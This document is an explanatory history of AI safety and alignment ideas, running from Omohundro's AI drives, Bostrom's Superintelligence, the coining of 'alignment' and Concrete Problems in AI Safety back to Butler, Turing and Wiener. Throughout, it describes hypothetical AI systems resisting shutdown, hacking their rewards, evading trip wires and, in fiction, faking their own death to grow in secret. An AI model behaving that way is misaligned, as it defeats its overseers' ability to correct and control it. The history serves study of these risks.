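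Omohundro argued that machines would tend to become like this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and fuel. A machine able to examine and rewrite itself would try to remove such flaws, and according to economic theory, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising a single measure of value. But that measure could be almost anything, including how well the machine obeys its operators, so consistency alone doesn't make a robot fight the technician. Removing flaws also takes effort, as Omohundro acknowledged. Burden et al. add that humans are the most generally intelligent species known, yet do not obviously maximise anything.

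Mark Waser, who also worked on machine ethics, made a different objection in 2008. He thought intelligent behaviour tends towards ethical behaviour because agents benefit from cooperating. That is plausible for agents of similar strength, but much less so for a machine that no longer needs anyone's help.

Omohundro remembered objections from his audiences that were often less careful. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he described people standing up, red in the face, and shouting that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others told him he was treating machines as human, or that his argument applied only to creatures that had evolved. He had expected people to agree there was a problem and start designing safer systems. He was not trying to stop research, and wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines suitable goals was extremely hard.

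### Legg, Hassabis and Thiel

Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Switzerland in 2008. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, the theorist who later praised Chalmers's article. The two had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a game, a maze or anything else that gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over all environments a computer could simulate.

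Suppose there were only two environments, with descriptions of 2 and 4 bits and therefore weights of 1/4 and 1/16. An agent that scored 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second would have an intelligence of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.0625 × 0.4 = 0.225. A specialist that scored 0 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second would have an intelligence of only 0.0625. No program can calculate K in general, so the formula is a definition and not a practical test.

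The definition measures how well a machine gets its reward, but not whether the reward is good for anybody else. In his last chapter, Legg discussed whether building such machines was a good idea. He thought a superintelligent machine would have almost absolute power, and that people should prepare for it. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his work.

Legg then moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2010 they founded DeepMind to build AGI. Their third co-founder was Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since they were teenagers.

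Accounts of how DeepMind found its first investor differ in emphasis. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the magazine 1843, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who paid for the event. Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives more of the credit to Legg's contacts, according to *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm. In that account, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The accounts can both be true, since Hassabis needed the lecture as a reason to be there and Legg already knew people at the event.

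Thiel's company Founders Fund paid $1.85 million for a quarter of DeepMind, valuing the company at $7.4 million, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Thiel was by then also the Singularity Institute's largest donor, but fear of AI does not seem to have been his main motive for investing. He had told the 2009 Summit that a robot uprising was not his biggest fear. Another review of Mallaby's book, *Book review* on LessWrong, reports that he liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few other people believed in the idea. By late 2012 he would not invest more because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream.

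When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, Hassabis bargained for a committee to oversee how the technology was used. The Millicosm reviewer calls the committee a complete failure.

Yudkowsky helped find money for one of the first companies set up to build AGI. He studied the dangers of such machines while Legg set out to build one, but both believed that AGI was possible and dangerous. In 2010, hardly any ordinary investor would have believed it was possible.

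### The AAAI panel

The largest scientific society in the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the subject in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. An AAAI page lists 25 members, counting the chairs. The panel included Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Thomas Dietterich, who worked on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, who built self-driving cars; and Margaret Boden, who studied the philosophy of AI. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI was a member.

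The members corresponded for several months and then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for altering DNA. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the situations were very different. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a new technique, whereas AI was progressing steadily and some of its researchers found the pace disappointing.

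The panel divided its work among three groups. The first, led by David McAllester, examined the speed of progress, the possible loss of human control, and earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. The second looked at nearer-term problems such as privacy, how machines might explain their reasoning to people, and malicious software that learns about its victims. The third considered law and ethics, including who should pay when a machine makes a costly mistake, and what happens when a machine appears to have feelings it does not have.

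That August the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a coming Singularity and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The first group suggested that scientists explain to the public why these outcomes were unlikely and turn attention back to shorter-term problems.

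The panel's members did agree that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could work out how likely different versions were.

The report is very good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but much weaker evidence that they were right. Horvitz and Selman recommended telling the public the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort", but they gave hardly any apart from the slow pace of progress. They did not discuss whether a machine with an ordinary goal would resist being switched off, although Omohundro had argued a year before the meeting that it would.

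### What students read

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* was by far the most widely used textbook in the field. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", and the 2003 edition listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success. The third edition, published at the end of 2009, was the first to discuss Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Omohundro's paper.

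As MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) points out, Russell and Norvig's textbook gives one or two paragraphs each to five risks, such as unemployment and the loss of accountability, and then three and a half pages to human extinction. The textbook describes three ways AI might be more dangerous than other software. A machine might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile-defence system detects a nonexistent attack and launches a counterattack. People might give it the wrong goal. For example, a machine told to minimise human suffering could do so by killing everyone, since people always find some way to suffer. A machine that learns might also develop behaviour that nobody intended. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious case, and quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion.

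They summarised Yudkowsky as saying that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while expecting their designs to contain flaws and the machine to change as it learned. They called this a problem of "mechanism design" and of "checks and balances". Mechanism design usually means setting rules for several parties with different interests, but Yudkowsky was mainly worried about the goals of a single machine. Students therefore got a somewhat altered version of his view. The textbook came closer to it with the example of a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its time, which would now be fighting to restore slavery.

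Russell and Norvig gave Omohundro a single sentence, on how even a chess program might endanger society. They paired it with Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. They concluded that any program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards.

According to MIRI, 1,200 universities used the book. But the passage was in chapter 26 of 27, so many courses probably never reached it.

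### Why most researchers stayed away

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the AI field had always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI but had given "little or no consideration" to what would happen if it succeeded. When the third edition of his AI textbook appeared, he says, the people who worried about superhuman AI were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". Russell himself became convinced that the question belonged in the mainstream only in 2013. That year he organised a panel on the effects of AI at one of the field's main conferences, and the speakers included Thrun and Anders Sandberg of FHI.

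Selman gave a similar account of the AAAI panel about five years after it met, in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the members saw a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel had found them "too alarmist" and perhaps exaggerated.

The members also had to consider AI's reputation. Horvitz and Selman noted that the panel had met while the public was becoming excited about radical outcomes, and mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. Twice before, AI researchers had made great promises, and disappointment and a loss of funding had followed. Researchers who had lived through one of these periods had reason to avoid anyone who predicted superintelligence, whether the prediction was of paradise or catastrophe.

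When he wrote his slides, Selman thought that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that machines were beginning to see and hear, after more than fifty years of work. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that assumed some other system would give the machine a picture of its surroundings, and this was now possible. He also mentioned the success of neural networks, which many of his colleagues had given up on, and the money that large companies were spending. These were all reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, but they had no bearing on whether such a machine would have safe goals, which Yudkowsky and Omohundro had been arguing about for years.

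## How did AI safety enter machine learning, and why is it called alignment?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014, soon after neural networks overtook other methods at recognising images and began to play Atari games well. By 2018 DeepMind and OpenAI both employed researchers to work on safety, and many people in the field called the subject "alignment", a word that hardly anyone had applied to AI before the end of 2014.

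### "Superintelligence"

Bostrom first described how something far more intelligent than people might arise, for example through genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, or software copies of human brains. He considered AI the most plausible route, partly because engineers can copy a program, edit it and give it more memory.

He described the speed of improvement with a simple formula:

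rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose that developers supply 10 units of effort a year against a recalcitrance of 5, so the system gains 2 points a year. If the system then learns to do AI research and adds 90 units, it gains 20 points a year. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system does more of this work than its developers. He did not rule out a slow rise in intelligence, but thought people should take a faster one seriously. If the rise were fast, a single project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world.

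According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. In 1998 Yudkowsky believed the opposite, that a superintelligence would work out what is truly good and act on it. Bostrom combined the thesis with Omohundro's argument that a machine with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. A superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would then have no reason to spare people and would have reasons to take the resources they need.

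The orthogonality thesis only concerns which minds are possible. Whether engineers would build a dangerous one depends on how hard it is to specify a safe goal, and Bostrom spent much of the book on that problem. Burden et al. give the example of a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be completely certain of its count, so it keeps counting, and it could become slightly more certain by turning the planet into counting equipment. Bostrom also examined "oracles", machines that only answer questions, and found that most of the obvious precautions were less safe than they looked.

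Readers of the extropian list and LessWrong had seen much of this before. The paperclip example dated from 2003, and the advice to speed up protective technologies from 2002. Bostrom took from Yudkowsky the comparison that places a village idiot and Einstein close together on a scale that extends to superintelligence. He organized the ideas carefully in an Oxford University Press book that people outside the community could read from start to finish.

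### How reviewers received it

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) concluded that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could ignore superintelligence for now. He found the policy chapters less impressive because they gave little help in deciding which technologies to slow down or speed up.

The main dispute was again about speed. Hanson repeated his view from the 2008 debate that "intelligence" is a name for many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it. The formula assumes that more effort brings faster progress, but Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that problems might get harder so quickly that intelligence reaches a limit, which could explain why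 whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. He added that nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

Celebrities including Bill Gates and Elon Musk also endorsed the book, and their endorsements provoked a more hostile response. Some newspaper columnists replied that existing AI was very limited. Brundage thought they had missed the point, because Bostrom's case for starting early was based on how long the safety problem might take to solve. The Utopia or Dystopia blog post *Is AI a Myth* (2014) lists the philosopher John Searle and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier among several prominent sceptics who spoke out that autumn.

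Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, a talk that the online magazine Edge published on 14 November, compared belief in superintelligence to religion. He thought the myth made people trust poor recommendations and hid the work of people, such as translators, whose data the programs used without payment. He also asked his audience to imagine cheap killer drones that anyone could print at home. He argued that it would make no difference whether teenagers or an AI sent them out, so society should worry about the drones. This is a good argument about a known weapon, but it is weaker against a machine that could find ways to do harm that nobody had thought to restrict.

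Stuart Russell answered later that month in a comment called "Of Myths and Moonshine". He agreed that many arguments for AI risk were poor, but said the critics were ignoring the better ones by Omohundro and Bostrom. He argued that the danger came from machines that are very good at making decisions, conscious or not, because they may pursue an objective that leaves out something people care about. A program that optimises such an objective will often push whatever was left out to an extreme.

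Suppose a program plans a factory's production, and each 1,000 litres of waste the factory dumps in a river raises output by one unit, up to a limit of 100,000 litres. If the program's objective includes output but not the river, it will have the factory dump all 100,000 litres to gain 100 units, even if the factory already makes a million.

Russell wanted the field to change its aim from pure intelligence to intelligence that was "provably aligned with human values". He called the task the "value alignment problem".

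### Who chose the word?

The phrase "value alignment" dates back to at least 2002, when it appeared in the title of Shapiro and Schachter's *User-agent value alignment*. The paper treated a computer program as something like an employee whose values differ from the employer's, and looked for conditions under which the user could trust it. Few people noticed the paper; *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong post on the history of the term, counted 18 citations and considered it only plausible that Russell got the phrase from there.

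MIRI changed its vocabulary at almost the same time as Russell's comment. Its draft research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014, but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave these dates in an online discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, and recalled that Russell had suggested the word to MIRI earlier in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. According to a second-hand account, Yudkowsky remembers this too, and remembers that both Russell and MIRI disliked Bostrom's name for the subject, "the control problem".

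However, another participant in the discussion had just asked Russell about this at an event, and reported that he denied coining the name. The two reports could both be true, since Russell could have recommended the word without inventing it. The drafts are better evidence than anyone's memory, but they show only when MIRI changed its wording. They are consistent with Russell having privately suggested the word, but don't prove that he did.

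MIRI released the agenda on 23 December with a notice, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They divided the work into three challenges: making a machine that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying good goals, and making sure the machine lets its programmers correct their mistakes.

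Most of the agenda concerned the first challenge and took a mathematical approach to it. Soares and Fallenstein compared the state of the field to that of machine chess in 1836, when Edgar Allan Poe argued in an essay that no mechanism could play the game because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it, by searching a tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein thought general intelligence still lacked a description like Shannon's, and that researchers should work out the theory before building a machine whose mistakes could kill people.

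Yudkowsky adopted the new word in 2015. Christiano, whose blog was then called *AI Control*, took it up in 2016 after Bensinger suggested it, and had renamed the blog *AI Alignment* by 2018. The LessWrong post attributes much of the term's later spread to a newsletter that Rohin Shah started in April 2018. Its author concludes that nearly everyone who now talks about "AI alignment" got the term at least partly from MIRI. That is plausible for Christiano and the people he worked with. But if Bensinger remembers correctly, MIRI got it from Russell, whose group at Berkeley also used "value alignment" in its papers.

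### What changed when "Friendly AI" went

Yudkowsky explained his preference for the term in *AI alignment*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. He compared alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction, and thought "control" suggested wrestling with a rocket already heading the wrong way. He also thought "safety" sounded like an optional extra, whereas engineers treat keeping a bridge up as part of designing it. Bensinger said MIRI left "value" out of the term because teaching a machine what to value was only one part of the problem.

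The older term named the desired result, a machine that is good for people. In his writing on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky distinguished two ways to miss it. Programmers might fail to give the machine the goal they intended, or they might succeed and find that the goal was bad. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the corresponding tasks "aimability" and "goalcraft", and criticizes the use of "alignment" for both when nearly all the technical work is on aimability.

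People using the word also disagreed about whose values they meant. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problems Problem* (2017), a post on a political science blog, reported that AI researchers who talked about value-aligned AI usually said, when pressed, that they meant "the user's values", while Russell had written about the whole human race. A user's wants are preferences, and they may be bad for everyone else. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell accepted that "preferences" was the clearer term. He said he wanted machines to bring him the right pizza and not accidentally destroy the human race, and was not trying to settle moral questions for anyone.

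Yudkowsky's definition covered everything needed for advanced AI to produce good outcomes. Christiano thought this was far too broad because it would include work on fairness, and even on making AI more capable, if either helped. In 2018 he proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants.

The narrower meaning of "alignment" probably helped the word spread. An engineer can try to make a program do what its user wants without having a view on superintelligence or the good of humanity. Under this meaning, a company can also make progress on alignment by building a more obedient product, which would have counted as Friendly AI only if it was also good for people.

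### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies. From 2 to 5 January 2015, it held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and people who had been writing about AI risk for years.

The institute then published an open letter calling for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The first four signatories were Russell, Thomas Dietterich, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. The last three had served on the AAAI's sceptical 2009 panel, and Dietterich was now the AAAI's president. Their signatures show that the subject had become respectable. They had not necessarily come to agree with Bostrom, since the letter was mild enough for almost any AI researcher to sign.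 The attached research agenda discussed jobs, law, software verification and security at length, and also covered the long-term problem of keeping control of very capable machines.

Later that month Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, about five times what MIRI expected to spend in 2016. Brundage noted that $1.5 million of this went to a centre led by Bostrom. In July the institute announced 37 projects, which together received about $7 million. One project summary on the Future of Life Institute website proposes a mathematical framework for studying "value alignment".

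Many recipients were university computer scientists who had never worked with MIRI, but MIRI had some influence over what the money was for. In its guide for applicants, the institute thanked Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda and Muehlhauser for a list of strategic questions. Academics could take up the older community's topics because grants were available, even if they had never read its blogs.

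### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) did more than any other paper to turn these topics into ordinary machine-learning research. It dealt with "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend. It illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and suggested experiments for each. Three of the six researchers worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

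| Problem | What the robot might do | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. | Have a program move a block past randomly placed vases, and see if it avoids them without instructions to do so. |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, if it earns reward for seeing no mess. | Build a simulated world in which a program can distort its own perception, and train it to pursue real results anyway. |
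| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can rarely ask whose things are whose. | Train a program to play Atari games when it can see its true reward only a few times. |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. | Build simple worlds whose disasters a careful program could learn to predict. |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. | Train a speech recogniser that can tell when a noisy recording or unfamiliar accent makes it unreliable. |

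The last two problems already had a sizeable literature in machine learning, while the first three were closer to the older community's worries. Reward hacking includes wireheading. Under scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues warned against rewarding a robot whenever its user seems happy, a plan close to the one Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2003. The vase, like the river in the factory example, is something people care about that the objective leaves out.

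Amodei and colleagues differed in working through many ideas in enough detail that a graduate student could start testing one straight away. To prevent side effects, for example, a programmer might penalise a robot for every change in the room since it started work. But the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing anything. The programmer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still. That works better, unless the robot is carrying a heavy box and standing still would be dangerous.

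They also explained why they avoided discussing superintelligence. They thought people could discuss accidents usefully without extreme scenarios, and that bringing in such scenarios could lead to speculation that "lack[s] precision". They cited critical responses to Bostrom's book by the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has 170 references, including Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, Hibbard's 2012 paper on wireheading and five papers by MIRI researchers. On side effects, it cites an informal 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong of FHI about machines that change the world as little as possible. It does not cite *Creating Friendly AI* or anything by Good, Vinge, Omohundro, Wiener or Turing. It covers FHI and MIRI in one paragraph near the end, under the heading "Futurist Community", and describes MIRI's work as more philosophical than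 its own.

The acknowledgements suggest that the paper owed more to the older community than its reference list indicates. Amodei and colleagues thanked Legg, Karnofsky, Beckstead, Toby Ord and MIRI's Jessica Taylor, among others, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme supported Christiano's work. They also said that informal writing by Christiano and his co-author Jacob Steinhardt had inspired parts of the paper.

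Amodei and colleagues suggested leaving a deliberate weakness in a system as a "trip wire", to warn operators if the machine exploits it. They admitted that a sufficiently capable machine might recognise the trap and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere. This is a limit of the experimental approach, because tests on simple programs reveal little about that case, which worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky most.

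MIRI was moving towards machine learning as well. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas, some aimed at giving systems better objectives and others at limiting the damage when the objective is wrong. DeepMind researchers turned several of the five problems into tiny simulated worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They tested two standard learning programs, which became good at earning the reward they received but failed when it differed from what the designers wanted. The researchers expected this because neither program could detect the difference. The tests gave later researchers a baseline to improve on.

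### Russell's uncertain robot

In 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In conference slides, Russell (2017) summed up his approach in three ideas. A robot's only objective should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and it should learn about them mainly from human behaviour.

An article on the Future of Life Institute website describes a hypothetical household robot that has to make a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the cat. A robot that was unsure how its owner felt about the cat would have a reason to ask first.

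The same uncertainty could make a robot accept being switched off. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it lets her switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it does better by not disabling the switch. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer of what she wants, and it depends on her recognising a bad plan. In other slides, Russell acknowledged that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that their values differ, but he was encouraged by the huge amount of evidence about how people behave.

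Yudkowsky had proposed something very similar in *Creating Friendly AI*, but Russell didn't necessarily take the idea from him. Russell had his own route to it through "inverse reinforcement learning", a method for working out what someone wants by watching what they do. He and Andrew Ng had published a paper on it in 2000.

### Learning from human preferences

*Timeline of AI safety* dates the growth of OpenAI's safety work to 2016. Amodei had moved there by June 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In it, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), including Amodei and Legg, taught programs tasks without giving them a score to maximise.

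A program first tries actions in a game or a simulated robot body. People then watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behavior and choose the clip that looks closer to the goal. A neural network, the reward predictor, is trained to assign rewards that would explain their choices. The program learns to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can, while people compare more clips to improve the predictor.

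If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the predictor assigns to two clips, it estimates the chance that a person will prefer the first as

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With rewards of 2 and 1, the chance that the person chooses the first clip is about 73 percent. If the person chooses the second, training narrows or reverses the gap between the rewards. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 percent chance that the person answered at random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

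On eight simulated robotics tasks, programs trained on about 700 human comparisons nearly matched programs trained on the true score. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. The method beat ordinary training at Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. It never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which people could recognize but had no good way to describe in a formula. This took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

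The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The evidence was limited, however, because they ran each experiment with human feedback only once and judged the backflips themselves.

Christiano and colleagues ran into a failure like the one Yudkowsky had described in his argument with Hibbard. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Like Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine, it was maximising a fixed and faulty estimate of what people wanted. They found that people needed to keep giving feedback while the program learned. This works as long as people can see from the clips that something is wrong, but Yudkowsky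 had worried about a machine that would behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

AI companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots, including ChatGPT.

### The Alignment Forum

By late 2018, the new term "alignment" was appearing in the titles of industry papers, such as DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Meanwhile, the team behind LessWrong had built the AI Alignment Forum, a separate site for technical discussion. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *AI Alignment Forum*, a test version opened on 10 July 2018 and the site officially launched on 29 October. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which researchers working on MIRI's mathematical problems had used since about 2015.

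The founders wanted leading researchers to discuss new ideas there and newcomers to learn the field. They said their first priority was to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI, a purpose "Concrete Problems" had not emphasized.

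## Which earlier thinkers were claimed as forerunners, and who was forgotten?

On 31 March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser posted a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI on LessWrong, where he wrote as lukeprog. It covered 1863 to 1993 and was part of the same series as his history of the field. He listed works under the ideas he thought they had introduced, and left out those that only predicted AI or repeated an earlier point. A reader suggested adding *The Terminator*, saying that most people thought of it when they heard about AI risk, and Muehlhauser asked what new idea the film had contributed.

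This rule helps identify who had an idea first, but it is of little use for tracing who passed the idea on. Several people on the list had no readers among the founders of the AI-risk community.

### Butler and the novelists

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published the letter "Darwin among the Machines" under the name "Cellarius" in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. He wrote that people were steadily giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and over the ages would find themselves "the inferior race". He recommended destroying every machine immediately.

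It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this. Two years later he argued in the same newspaper that machines were extra limbs that made people more capable. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), he gave the case against machines to a scholar in an imaginary country that had got rid of them.

Histories of AI risk now usually start with Butler. The wiki article by pedrochaves et al. begins with him, and Burden et al. mention him beside *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's robot stories. His Victorian warning helps historians show that the worry is older than computers, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky or Bostrom learned anything from it.

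Turing and Wiener, however, knew Butler's work. When Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, he ended with a reference to Butler's *Erewhon*. Muehlhauser cut the quotation off just before that reference, so a reader of his timeline could easily think Butler and Turing had reached the same conclusion independently.

The timeline also includes fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill everyone but one man. Asimov's robots have built-in laws against harming people, and in many of his stories those laws go wrong, as similar laws do in a 1947 story by Jack Williamson. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines takes over the world. Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that spreads by breaking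 into computers and fakes its own death so it can grow in secret.

Citing novelists as forerunners was awkward for people who wanted scientists to listen. One reader asked Muehlhauser to describe Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because so many people dismissed AI risk as science fiction.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann lectured in 1948 on the theory of automata, machines that carry out operations by themselves, and the text was published in 1951. He noted that living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and that evolution has made them more complex over long periods. Yet people commonly believed that a machine could only make something simpler than itself. If machine A builds machine B, A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment for following it, so A seems bound to be the more complicated of the two.

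Von Neumann concluded that there must be a threshold below which machines can only build simpler machines and above which they can copy themselves or "even construct higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he said that above the threshold the building process could become "explosive".

If a machine has a complexity of 100 and each machine builds one that is 10 percent simpler, complexity falls to about 35 after ten generations. If each machine builds one that is 10 percent more complex, it rises to about 259.

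Muehlhauser thought von Neumann had come very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Good later described. The ideas are similar, but von Neumann was trying to explain how reproduction and evolution are possible. In the passages on the timeline, he did not discuss how fast machines might improve or what would happen to people if they did.

The AI-risk community first knew von Neumann for a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in a tribute published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. As Ulam remembered it, the conversation was about the approach of "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which life as people knew it could not continue. Vinge quoted this in his 1993 essay, which the extropians read closely, and Burden et al. credit von Neumann with the first use of the term "singularity".

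Von Neumann's remark is second-hand, and Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, not superhuman machines. Vinge had been using the word "singularity" since the early 1980s. The quotation linked the word to a famous earlier thinker, but it doesn't show where Vinge got it.

### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing spoke about the long-term danger of thinking machines at least twice in 1951. He wrote "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. After describing how a machine might learn from experience, he predicted that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. No scholarly journal printed the talk until 1996.

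In the other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast that May, he considered whether people could keep machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought people would feel humbled even if this worked. If the danger came at all, he expected it within the next thousand years.

Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think does not warn about machines taking over, and Muehlhauser deliberately left it off the timeline. An AI safety paper that cites Turing may be citing this paper or either of two talks he gave for a general audience. Both talks discuss machines taking over, but neither explains why a machine would want control.

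### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In May 1960, *Science* published his *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a version of a lecture he had given to scientists in Chicago on 27 December 1959. In it, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. He pointed out that a program that learned to play draughts could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

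His main worry was that a machine might work so fast that it finished before anyone understood what it was doing, when being able to switch it off would no longer help. He compared people in that position to a patient whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his legs.

He gave two examples of what could go wrong:

- A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier, he has a mountain of unsellable bottles and may be bankrupt.
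- A learning machine controls a country's nuclear weapons. It cannot learn from real nuclear wars, so its programmers train it on a war game. If the rules for winning the game leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition matters because an owner who is watching a bottle factory can correct a bad instruction after losing a few thousand bottles. If he can't step in, the instruction has to be right the first time. Yudkowsky had the same worry about superintelligence.

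Wiener added that people want a machine to be both intelligent and obedient, as slaveholders had wanted their slaves to be, but cannot fully have both. He suspected that clever Greek slaves had often controlled their Roman masters. But he did not argue, as Omohundro later did, that a machine would resist being switched off because it could not achieve its goal once off.

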